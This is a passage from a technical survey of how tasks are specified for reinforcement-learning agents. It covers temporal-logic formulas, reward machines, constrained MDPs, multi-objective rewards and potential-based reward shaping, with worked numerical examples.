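| F G up | The pendulum eventually gets upright and stays there | No | No |
| up ∧ X up | The pole is up now and at the next step | Yes | Yes |

The coffee task becomes F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬broken. The G makes "never" apply forever, so a robot that delivers the coffee and breaks a cup a year later has failed, whereas with the reward machine it had already succeeded. The English instruction allows both readings, so the designer has to choose one when writing it formally.

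Alur and colleagues note that a designer can check a learned policy against a formula regardless of how the agent learned it. However, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that reward machines can express a task that formulas cannot, and vice versa.

### From a formula to a reward

Most methods for learning from LTL have four steps. First, a program translates the formula into an automaton, which is like a reward machine except that it has a rule for accepting infinite trajectories instead of rewards. For the formula G F charger, which means "visit the charger again and again", the automaton needs two states. It enters the first whenever the robot is at the charger and the second whenever the robot isn't, and it accepts a trajectory if it enters the first infinitely often. Second, the method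 pairs the environment's states with the automaton's states, as with a reward machine. Third, it assigns rewards to these pairs. Fourth, it runs a standard learning algorithm.

The third step is the hard one, because maximising the return should also maximise the probability that the formula is true. Alur and colleagues prove that this is impossible with a fixed discount below 1, even for "eventually reach the goal", if one specification has to work for all transition probabilities. Suppose one action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck. A second action leads to a place from which the robot reaches the goal with probability q at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the first action is worth 0.9. The value of the second depends on q and the discount:

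| Discount | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The second action should always rank higher, but under any fixed discount it does not once q is small enough. The proof covers every reward machine and even rewards that depend on the entire history, so giving the reward more memory does not help.

However, the theorem requires a discount below 1. White's format also allows a discount of 1, so it can express F goal and G up exactly, using the undiscounted encodings for reaching and avoiding.

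Formulas about repetition are harder. In 2020, Bozkurt and colleagues proposed using two discounts. In accepting states, such as those at the charger, the reward is 1 − γ₁ and the discount is γ₁. In all other states the reward is 0 and the discount γ₂ is between γ₁ and 1. To see why this works, set γ₂ to 1. A trajectory that visits the charger infinitely often then has a return of

(1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1

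A trajectory that visits it exactly n times has a return of 1 − γ₁ⁿ. At γ₁ = 0.99, the return is 0.18 for 20 visits but 0.99 for 500, which is almost the same as the return for visiting it forever.

This can make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose one patrol route has a 10% chance of failing before the first visit and never fails after that, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. Another route starts with a visit, but the robot has a 0.1% chance of breaking down permanently before each later visit. It is certain to break down eventually, so this route satisfies the formula with probability 0. At γ₁ = 0.99, the second route's expected return is 0.91, which is higher than the first route's 0.9. At γ₁ = 0.999, its return falls to 0.50, so the first route is preferred. But if the chance of a breakdown is 0.01% instead, the second route's return at γ₁ = 0.999 is again 0.91, and the wrong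 route is optimal.

For every environment and formula, a discount close enough to 1 gives the right answer, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Alur and colleagues found the same weakness in another approach, which stops the episode with a small probability at each accepting state. In practice, researchers set that approach's parameter to a high default value and hope it is high enough.

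### Average rewards

An alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over unlimited time, which gives early and late steps equal weight. Alur and colleagues show that a reward machine with this objective can express both "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay safe". For the first, it gives a reward of 1 at every step once the robot has reached the goal.

The formula G F charger, which requires the robot to visit the charger infinitely often, is still hard to express as an average reward. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit, a robot that visits every tenth step averages 0.1 and one that visits every thousandth step averages 0.001, although both satisfy the formula. A route that visits every tenth step but has a 10% chance of failing at the start therefore averages 0.09, and it beats a route that visits every thousandth step and never fails. Alur and colleagues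 proved that no machine that reads only events can avoid such errors in every environment, but they left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states could.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that a reward machine can translate any ω-regular objective, a class that includes every LTL formula, into an average reward while preserving optimality. The paper first shows that memory is necessary, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car behaves forever like a car that never visited, so a Markov reward gives both the same average. A reward machine can track whether the car has made zero, one or more visits, and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

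For the general case, the machine needs more than the automaton's state. In a building where the robot can always get back to the charger, a reward of 1 in every state would make sitting in a corner optimal. The construction instead uses a group of combined states in which the robot can stay forever, and keep returning to the charger, by taking one fixed action in each state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step if the robot commits to such a group. The reward therefore contains part of a policy, much like a reward of 0 for each correct action and −1 for each wrong one, but a program computes it, so the designer only writes the formula. The simpler version of the construction requires information about which transitions are possible, but the main theorem drops this requirement.

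The paper also shows how to learn optimal policies in the limit by solving a sequence of discounted problems. This answers another of Alur and colleagues' open questions, whether any algorithm is certain to converge to an optimal policy for every LTL formula. But convergence in the limit gives no bound on how long learning takes. Any finite delay also leaves the average reward unchanged, even if a robot wastes its first million steps.

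Later work develops both kinds of translation. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies average-reward learning to continuing tasks such as industrial process control, in which the agent learns from one unending interaction. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) keeps discounting but defines a discount function on the combined states, an approach similar to White's format. It proves that maximising the discounted return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, under an assumption common in this literature. Guarantees for continuous states and actions remain an open problem.

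A correct translation can still be hard to learn from, because the reward often changes only at the boundary between success and failure. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) smooths the automaton's transitions so that a small change in an action produces a small change in the return. In an example where the agent chooses how hard to decelerate, the smoothed returns differ noticeably from the exact ones only near that boundary. Away from the boundary, the return is still almost flat, so the agent can learn little about which way to adjust.

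### Which formulas an agent can learn

Learning in the limit is a weak guarantee for anyone who has to deploy a robot. A stronger guarantee is that the algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that after a bounded number of steps it produces a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

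Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. In the table of formulas, only the last row meets this condition. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee is possible for safety formulas such as G up.

The proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p and the other to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal eventually with probability 1. But until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess, and with N attempts the chance of never leaving is (1 − p)ᴺ. The number of attempts it needs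 is therefore at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 attempts when p is 0.1, about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues then tested existing algorithms in these environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They counted how many samples each algorithm needed to get within 0.1 of the best policy in 90% of runs. This number rose steeply as p fell. They call the increase exponential, although their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p.

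This result does not apply to discounted rewards, because discounting changes the task. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.99, the right action has a value of only about 0.0001 when p is one in a million. An agent that picks the wrong action has no chance of reaching the goal, but its value is still within ε of the best policy's for any reasonable ε.

For the same reason, a small error in the estimated probabilities can ruin a policy that is optimal for a formula. In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, the first action keeps the agent safe forever and the second leads to an unsafe state. Suppose the agent's model wrongly gives each action a one-in-a-million chance of doing something else. Repeating the first action then seems certain to end in failure, while the second seems to have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to permanent safety, so the agent chooses the second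 and is certain to fail. Under discounted rewards, small errors in a model cause only small losses. Alur and colleagues use this difference to prove that when safety formulas are translated into discounted rewards in the way these methods do, no translation can ensure that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula.

These are worst-case results, and Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states. They suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. Yang and colleagues list several ways to regain some form of guarantee. A designer can set a deadline, for example by asking for the pole to stay up for 100 steps instead of forever. An algorithm can also report how close to optimal its policy is known to be, even if it sometimes has to report that this is unknown. Littman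 and colleagues' version of LTL instead changes the meaning of the formula by making requirements expire at random.

The remaining option is for the designer to supply information about the environment, such as the smallest probability any possible transition can have. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.001, a few thousand attempts are enough to tell the two environments apart. The formula then keeps its original meaning, but the designer has to know something about the environment that the agent was supposed to discover.

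## Constraints and competing objectives

Many instructions put a limit on one quantity while the agent maximises another. A delivery robot might have to deliver as many parcels as possible while bumping into people less than once a week on average. A formula in linear temporal logic can't express this, because the formula is true or false of a single trajectory and the limit applies to an average over many. The usual model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has a reward plus separate costs with limits on them. Researchers disagree about whether CMDPs show a gap in what rewards can express or a flaw in the goals themselves.

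### Reward, cost and limit

In a CMDP, taking action a in state s has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). Write J(π) for a policy's expected discounted reward, C(π) for its expected discounted cost and b for the limit. The task is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

A task with several limits has a separate cost for each.

Both totals are linear in the policy's occupancy measure, which here gives a discounted count d(s, a) for each state and action. One can then choose the counts first and work out the policy afterwards, by solving a linear program:

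maximise Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ d(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ b

Σₐ d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) · Pr(s′, a′, s) for every state s

d(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The third line requires the visits to each state to equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals. Without it, the solution could contain counts that no policy produces. Dividing d(s, a) by the total count for state s gives the policy's probability of taking a there. This policy is stationary, so the agent needs no memory. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, adds that with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

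The smallest example has one decision between two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. An agent that chooses the risky action with probability p has an expected reward of p and an expected cost of p, so the best allowed policy has p = 0.5.

If a penalty replaces the limit, the reward becomes r − λc and the expected reward is p(1 − λ). The agent always takes the risk if λ is below 1 and never does if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every policy has the same expected reward. As with rock-paper-scissors, no reward for the two actions can make the even mixture the only optimal policy.

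### Averages, probabilities and single trajectories

Suppose the agent makes this choice ten times, without discounting, and the limit on total cost is 5. Three policies have the same expected reward and cost but differ in how often they exceed the limit.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Chance that the cost exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin before every choice | 5 | 5 | 38% |
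| Toss a coin once and repeat the same action | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Take the risk five times, then stay safe | 5 | 5 | 0% |

All three policies satisfy a limit on expected cost. If the cost may exceed 5 with a probability of at most 40%, the policy that tosses only once fails. If the limit applies to every trajectory, only the last policy, which has to keep count, is acceptable.

An ordinary CMDP limits only the expected cost, as in a rule that a robot may exceed its torque limit at most 1% of the time. This can be too weak or too strict for a designer who cares about the probability of violations. For example, suppose the limit is 5 and a policy has a cost of 2,000 on one trajectory in 200 and no cost on the others. Its expected cost is 10, so it violates the constraint, even though only 0.5% of its trajectories have a cost above 5.

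Discounting also weakens a limit on later costs. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a collision. A limit of 0.01 on the expected discounted number of collisions therefore permits a 2.7% chance of a collision at that step.

### What a Lagrange multiplier achieves

The penalty λ is still useful for solving the problem. Optimisation theory calls it a Lagrange multiplier, and combines it with the limit in a function called the Lagrangian:

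L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − b)

Each policy π can be judged by the lowest value of L over all λ ≥ 0. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L indefinitely. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of L is J(π). Choosing the policy that maximises this lowest value therefore solves the original problem.

For any fixed λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the resulting value of L is an upper bound on the reward of any policy that stays within the limit. In the example with one decision, the bound is 0.75 at λ = 0.5, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 2. The lowest bound, 0.5, equals the reward of the even mixture. The multiplier at that bound, λ = 1, is also the rate at which the best possible reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that reward by λ × 0.1 = 0.1.

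The multiplier doesn't determine the right policy, though. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of finding the correct λ and then just training an agent on r − λc. The even mixture is optimal for that reward, but so is always taking the risk.

Learning algorithms avoid this by raising λ during training when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. This can still go wrong. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes each round by 0.1 times the difference between the policy's cost and the limit, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. At first the agent always takes the risk, so λ rises by 0.05 per round and reaches 1 after 20 rounds. From then on the agent keeps switching between always taking the risk and never taking it.

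Szepesvári simulated an equivalent problem and found that only the slower-changing of the policy and the multiplier converged. He therefore recommends changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, and observes that nearly all the papers using two speeds did the opposite. However, he says he had not seen a complete analysis of his version, and the policy converged slowly in his simulation.

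A policy that keeps switching is less of a problem if the designer saves the policy from each round and chooses one at random before each run, which gives an expected cost of 0.5. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) treats constrained problems as a game between one player that chooses the policy and another that chooses the costs. It shows that no stationary reward function can express such tasks in general, but in this game the reward changes from round to round.

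Some designers can't accept a random policy, for example because an engineer may struggle to explain why a car's choice depended on a coin toss. Restricting the search to deterministic policies makes it much harder, because even deciding whether any of them meets the limits is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of N towns exactly once. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the starting town. If it comes back every N steps, its return is 1/(1 − γᴺ), and two limits can require exactly that return. A deterministic policy that meets both limits must visit N different towns before returning, so it solves the round-trip problem.

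### A limit of reward or a defect in the goal?

Szepesvári concludes that constrained problems are "genuinely different" from ordinary problems with the same states and actions, and that the reward hypothesis is therefore limiting. With more states, a reward can make the agent take the risk half the time. For instance, the designer could add a coin toss to the state and reward the agent for taking the risk only on heads. But the designer must know the right probability in advance, which means solving the problem before writing the reward.

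The meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (NeurIPS 2020) says that constraints can typically be built into the reward, but that explicit constraints are valuable because they are often easier to specify. The first claim is nearly right in many large environments. Suppose a robot visits 101 rooms equally often, the benefit of taking a risk differs in each room, and the robot may take the risk half of the time. The best policy takes the risk in the 50 rooms where the benefit is greatest, and half the time in the next-best room. A fixed penalty λ for taking the risk, if set correctly, gives the right choice in the other 100 rooms, and always avoiding the risk in that one loses very little. However, the right λ depends on the benefit in each room, so it has to change with the building.

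Bowling and colleagues raise a more serious objection to Szepesvári, arguing that constraints violate independence and continuity, two of the classical axioms of rational preference. The safe and risky actions show both violations.

- Independence: the even mixture is better than always taking the risk, which exceeds the limit. Now combine each option with an equal chance of the safe action. The agent then takes the risk with a probability of 25% or 50%. Both meet the limit, and the second earns more, so the preference reverses.
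- Continuity: the even mixture is better than the safe action, which is better than the risky one. There should be a gamble between the even mixture and the risky action that is exactly as good as the safe action. But any chance of the risky action puts the gamble over the limit and makes it worse than the safe action, while with no such chance it is better.

Bowling and colleagues make the argument with four histories and two rewards. Their example for continuity mistakenly treats a history with a positive second reward as violating a requirement that this reward be at least 0. The argument works with a history that does violate the requirement.

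This result arguably shows a defect in the goal. Independence fails because a safe outcome in one branch offsets risk in another, even though only one branch will happen. Szepesvári's two-state example shows how odd this can be. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first action counts. It receives a main reward and a second reward, which must average at least 0. On the right it earns 1 in both. On the left it can stay and earn 0 in both, or move right and earn 1 in the main reward and −1 in the second. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, it should move right from there 25% of the time. If it starts on the left half of the time, it should always move right. An agent that recalculated after finding itself on the left, with the same limit, would never move. In an ordinary decision process, by contrast, some policy is optimal from every starting state.

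On the other reading, the problem is with reward. A company that runs thousands of robots may have a legal limit on their average emissions. The different possible outcomes then all occur, on different robots, so a clean run on one can reasonably offset a dirty run on another. This goal is coherent, but no Markov reward for a single robot expresses it.

Bowling and colleagues agree with Szepesvári on the mathematics but not on whether a preference must satisfy the axioms to count as a goal. Neither answer follows from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues' reading seems more convincing for a single agent with one chance, and Szepesvári's when the average describes a real population of runs.

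### Limits that the agent must never violate

If the limit is zero, a penalty can work, because no policy can go below the limit and leave slack to use up by randomising. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 more than the safe route but has a 0.001 chance of an accident. With a penalty of K per accident, the shortcut's advantage is 1 − 0.001K, so the agent avoids it only if K is above 1,000. If the chance of an accident is 0.0001, K must be above 10,000. In any finite environment with a discount below 1, a large enough penalty exists as long as some policy avoids accidents completely, but no single penalty is large enough for every environment.

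The agent also has to be able to learn from the penalty. At K = 1,500, the shortcut is worth −0.5 on average, but almost every attempt earns 1 and a rare one loses nearly 1,500. To estimate this average from experience with a standard error of 0.25, an agent would need about 36,000 attempts, of which about 36 would end in accidents.

Too large a penalty can stop the agent from doing anything. If each delivery is worth 1 and has an unavoidable 0.0001 chance of an accident, a penalty of 20,000 makes staying at home optimal. A rule that forbids all accidents has the same effect, so a designer who wants the agent to make deliveries can limit the probability of accidents instead.

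A designer who knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their exact probabilities, can do without penalties by removing every action that might lead to an accident. If this leaves a state with no actions, the designer also removes the actions that might lead to that state, and so on.

If the agent may incur some cost but must not exceed a budget on any trajectory, the state can include the remaining budget. In the example with ten choices, the agent starts with a budget of 5, each risky action uses 1, and the risky action is unavailable at 0. An ordinary reward of 1 per risky action then makes taking exactly five risky actions optimal. Tracking the budget this way can require up to six times as many states.

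The budget changes the task if the original limit was on the expected cost. With a single choice and a limit of 0.5, a risky action would always exceed the budget, so the agent must take the safe action and earns 0 instead of the 0.5 it could earn under the expected-cost limit. If the original limit was on the probability of exceeding the budget, the designer can record the remaining budget and assign a cost of 1 the first time the agent overspends. The expected value of this cost equals the probability of overspending, and it still needs its own limit.

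### When one reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate prove a general result about combining objectives. They consider any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ under several rewards. If a single Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking in the same environment and with the same discount, then a weighted sum can do so:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The reason is again linearity. If two policies have the same return under each of the k rewards, they must also have the same return under the combined reward. A linear function of the occupancy measure that gives equal values to all such pairs of policies must be a weighted sum of the k returns, plus a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about combining the preferences of individuals into those of a group.

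They apply the theorem to four rules and find that one reward is enough only in degenerate cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough, according to Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, using each later one only to break ties | All rewards that distinguish policies rank them the same way or in exactly opposite ways |
| Worst case | By the lowest of the returns | The same reward gives the lowest return for every policy |
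| Thresholds | By how many returns reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
| Constraint | By the first return until it reaches its threshold, then by the second | Both rewards rank policies the same way, or the first return never exceeds its threshold or never falls below it |

The exception for constraints is slightly too broad because it includes limits that the best policies only just meet, such as a rule against ever crashing. Suppose an agent can work for a reward of 1, idle for a reward of 0, or crash. Policies that sometimes crash are ranked only by their chance of crashing, so working and idling must be equally good for them, but among policies that never crash, working must be better. No single reward can satisfy both conditions. A large penalty for crashing still makes "always work" optimal, so one reward is enough if the designer needs only the best policy,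 but not if the designer needs the correct ranking of all policies.

Suppose one action earns 1 in the first reward and another earns 1 in the second. An even mixture of the two is best under the worst-case rule, but under any weighted sum of the rewards, one of the actions alone is at least as good. Skalse and Abate apply the worst-case rule to expected returns, so a policy that tosses a coin at every step does as well as one that remembers how much of each reward it has collected. They suggest that the best policy may need this memory, which would be true if the rule applied to each trajectory.

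### Scalar and vector rewards

The same question is now disputed for artificial intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. By reward they mean a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They prefer this to multi-objective methods because they see maximising a single reward as the general problem, whose solution also covers the special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the multi-objective problem is the more general one, since a single number is a vector with one entry.

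The main technical argument against weighted sums is that they can miss good compromises. Suppose a car can choose a route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, one that scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, or one that scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and one of the extreme routes always scores at least 5, so the compromise never wins. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss also beats the compromise on average, with 5 for both speed and comfort. But a passenger who makes a single trip gets either no comfort or no speed. The weighted sum therefore misses something important only if the designer cares about each trip rather than the average.

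Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for an agent to learn about each objective separately. Such an agent can adapt quickly when someone's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again. Separate values also make decisions easier to explain, because people can see which trade-off led to each one. These advantages hold even if a weighted sum expresses the designer's preferences perfectly.

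Their argument from biology is weaker. They point out that food is worth more to a hungry animal, so the exchange rate between drives varies with context. A scalar reward can vary in the same way if the state includes hunger.

Vamplew and colleagues also warn about unbounded maximisation. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that develops sophisticated abilities just by collecting round pebbles, which Vamplew and colleagues compare to the thought experiment of a machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. A vector of rewards helps here only if someone includes safety among its entries.

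The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising a reward is enough for intelligence to emerge, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that it is for some abilities, such as imitation. The theorem by Skalse and Abate clearly supports Vamplew and colleagues on the other question, which is whether one number can express every trade-off a designer might want.

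Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Miura that vector Markov rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones. For example, no scalar Markov reward can express the task of taking opposite actions in a left and a right state. Suppose the agent starts on the left, alternates between the states and has a discount of 0.9. Its discounted count of action 1 is 5.3 if it takes that action only on the left, 4.7 if only on the right, 10 if in both states and 0 if in neither. Among deterministic policies, requiring this count to be between 4 and 6 accepts exactly the two that the designer wants. An agent that tosses a coin at every step also passes, with an expected count of 5. The two limits amount to two rewards, each with a minimum. According to Bowling and colleagues, the extra expressivity always comes from violating at least one axiom.

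### People with different discounts

Weighted sums work well for combining objectives that share a discount. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that they cause problems when the discounts differ, as they might if a household robot serves two people, one more patient than the other.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted returns.

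| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts work, which is the worst of the four plans.

This happens because the weights shift. Today, the agent values tomorrow's play at 0.5 of its usual value and tomorrow's work at 0.9, but when tomorrow comes, it weights them equally again. Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each person's preferences and the combined preferences all satisfy the classical axioms and stay consistent over time, and that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combination must then be a weighted sum, and it can stay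 consistent over time only if everyone has the same discount. White's transition-based discounts don't solve this, because the proof already allows for them.

The agent can solve this by remembering the shifted weights, which adds one number per objective to the state. On the second day, play then has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and one more day of play is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

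This makes the first day's preferences binding forever, which Pitis considers undesirable if preferences change. He suggests letting the old weights fade. In one of his examples, the agent gradually comes to value playing every tenth day. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This schedule is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, out of a possible 3.200.

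With a single discount, a linear program can check whether any policy meets the constraints. Szepesvári cites a proof by Eugene Feinberg that this check becomes NP-hard when the constraints have different discounts.

### Weights and limits in training language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between weights and limits. They can train a model to be as helpful as possible subject to a limit on harm, adjusting a multiplier during training. The type of limit also matters. If each answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, an average limit of 0.01 permits one maximally harmful answer in every hundred.

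*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) instead uses a fixed weight to train search agents, which are language models that look up information before answering. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving information. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so better retrieval can reverse the ranking of two answers only if their scores differ by less than 0.25. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 with a retrieval score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.65, while one that scores 0.5 with a retrieval score of 0.9 gets 0.725.

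To help choose the weight, the paper tests several candidate weights on 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five, and measures how often the bonus reverses the order of two attempts with different answer scores. This is a sensible check, but any positive weight can cause reversals if answer scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. A designer who wants retrieval only to break ties has a lexicographic preference. Requiring a minimum average answer score would limit how much accuracy the agent can give up for retrieval, but it would not rank every pair of attempts correctly either.

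## Auxiliary objectives: shaping, regularisers and side predictions

Developers reward a search agent for retrieving information only because they expect it to lead to better answers. Such a signal is called an auxiliary objective, and there are three kinds. A well-designed shaping reward gives the agent more frequent feedback without changing the ranking of policies. A regulariser, such as a bonus for acting randomly, changes which policy is best. A side prediction doesn't change the reward, only what the agent's neural network learns to represent.

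### A bonus that makes the agent go in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

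The same thing can happen in White's chain of three states, where every step has a reward of −1 and the episode ends when the agent goes right from s₃. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from s₁ to s₂. That move now gives a reward of 2 and moving back still gives −1, so each two-step loop adds 1 to the return. Going straight to the end has a return of 0, while the return from looping grows without limit, so the agent never finishes.

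Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. The bonus for a transition is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. With White's transition-based discounts, it becomes

F(s, a, s′) = γ(s, a, s′) · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

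The table compares the bonus of 3 with two potentials. The first potential is 1, 4 and 7 in states s₁, s₂ and s₃. The second is −3, −2 and −1 in the same states, which are their values under the best policy.

| Reward for | No bonus | Bonus of 3 | Potentials 1, 4, 7 | Potentials −3, −2, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| s₂ to s₃ | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
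| Right from s₃ (end) | −1 | −1 | −8 | 0 |
| One loop, s₁ to s₂ to s₁ | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Straight from s₁ to the end | −3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Both potentials leave the total reward for a loop at −2, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. They change the return from s₁ to the end by −Φ(s₁), which is −1 for the first and +3 for the second. The second makes the task very easy to learn, since every correct move earns 0 and every move back to an earlier state earns −2. But the designer must know the value of every state to write it, so in practice a potential is an estimate.

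### Why the bonus cancels

The proof works for any trajectory. Let Γₜ be the product of the discounts before step t, with Γ₀ = 1. The bonus at step t then adds this much to the return:

Γₜ · (γₜΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = Γₜ₊₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − ΓₜΦ(sₜ)

When one adds up the first n steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. The total is

ΓₙΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

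If the first term shrinks to 0, the bonus changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. With a constant discount, this is the argument behind the 1999 theorem. Since the argument applies to each trajectory separately, it also covers policies that have memory or see only part of the state.

The first term shrinks to 0 if the potentials are bounded and the agent keeps making transitions with a discount below 1. It may not shrink to 0 in an undiscounted task that never ends. Suppose a robot's only task is to avoid an accident, and it can stay safe forever in either of two rooms. If the potential is 0 in the first room, where the robot starts, and 5 in the second, the robot earns a shaping reward of 5 for moving to the second, although the rooms are equally good.

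Episodic tasks usually require every terminal state to have a potential of 0, a rule given in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). White's format does not need this rule if the designer uses the transition's own discount in the bonus instead of a constant. The discount of 0 at the end of the episode then removes the next state's potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change other than potential-based shaping may make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a given environment. In the chain, any bonus below 2 for moving from s₁ to s₂ leaves "always go right" optimal, because a loop still loses more reward than it gains. The designer needs to know how much reward a loop loses to choose such a bonus, but can use a potential safely without knowing this.

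The potential may also change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the sum still cancels if the bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. This is harder to guarantee when an algorithm learns from stored transitions, since their potentials may be out of date. Making the potential depend on the action is riskier. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method for converting any Markov reward into an action-dependent potential can change the optimal policy.

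Some developers now have language models write the shaping bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the task unchanged. Having the model write a potential function instead would be safer, since a bad potential can slow learning but can't change the task.

### The same task can still be harder to learn

The theorem concerns the ranking of policies and doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for some algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential instead of at 0. So a good potential gives the agent a head start, but with a poor one it has to correct wrong estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence extends to neural networks.

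*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured the effect on small grids with an agent that saw only the squares around it. In one task the agent had to find the single gap in a line of lava. The paper compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest walkable path, with ten runs of each. The table gives the results for the larger of two fields of view. Deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps that ended in lava.

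| Bonus | Final success | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 29% |
| Reward for approaching, no penalty for retreating | 0% | 8% |

The last version repeats the bicycle mistake, and none of its 20 runs across two tasks learned anything except loops. Its death rate is low only because an agent going back and forth rarely reaches the lava.

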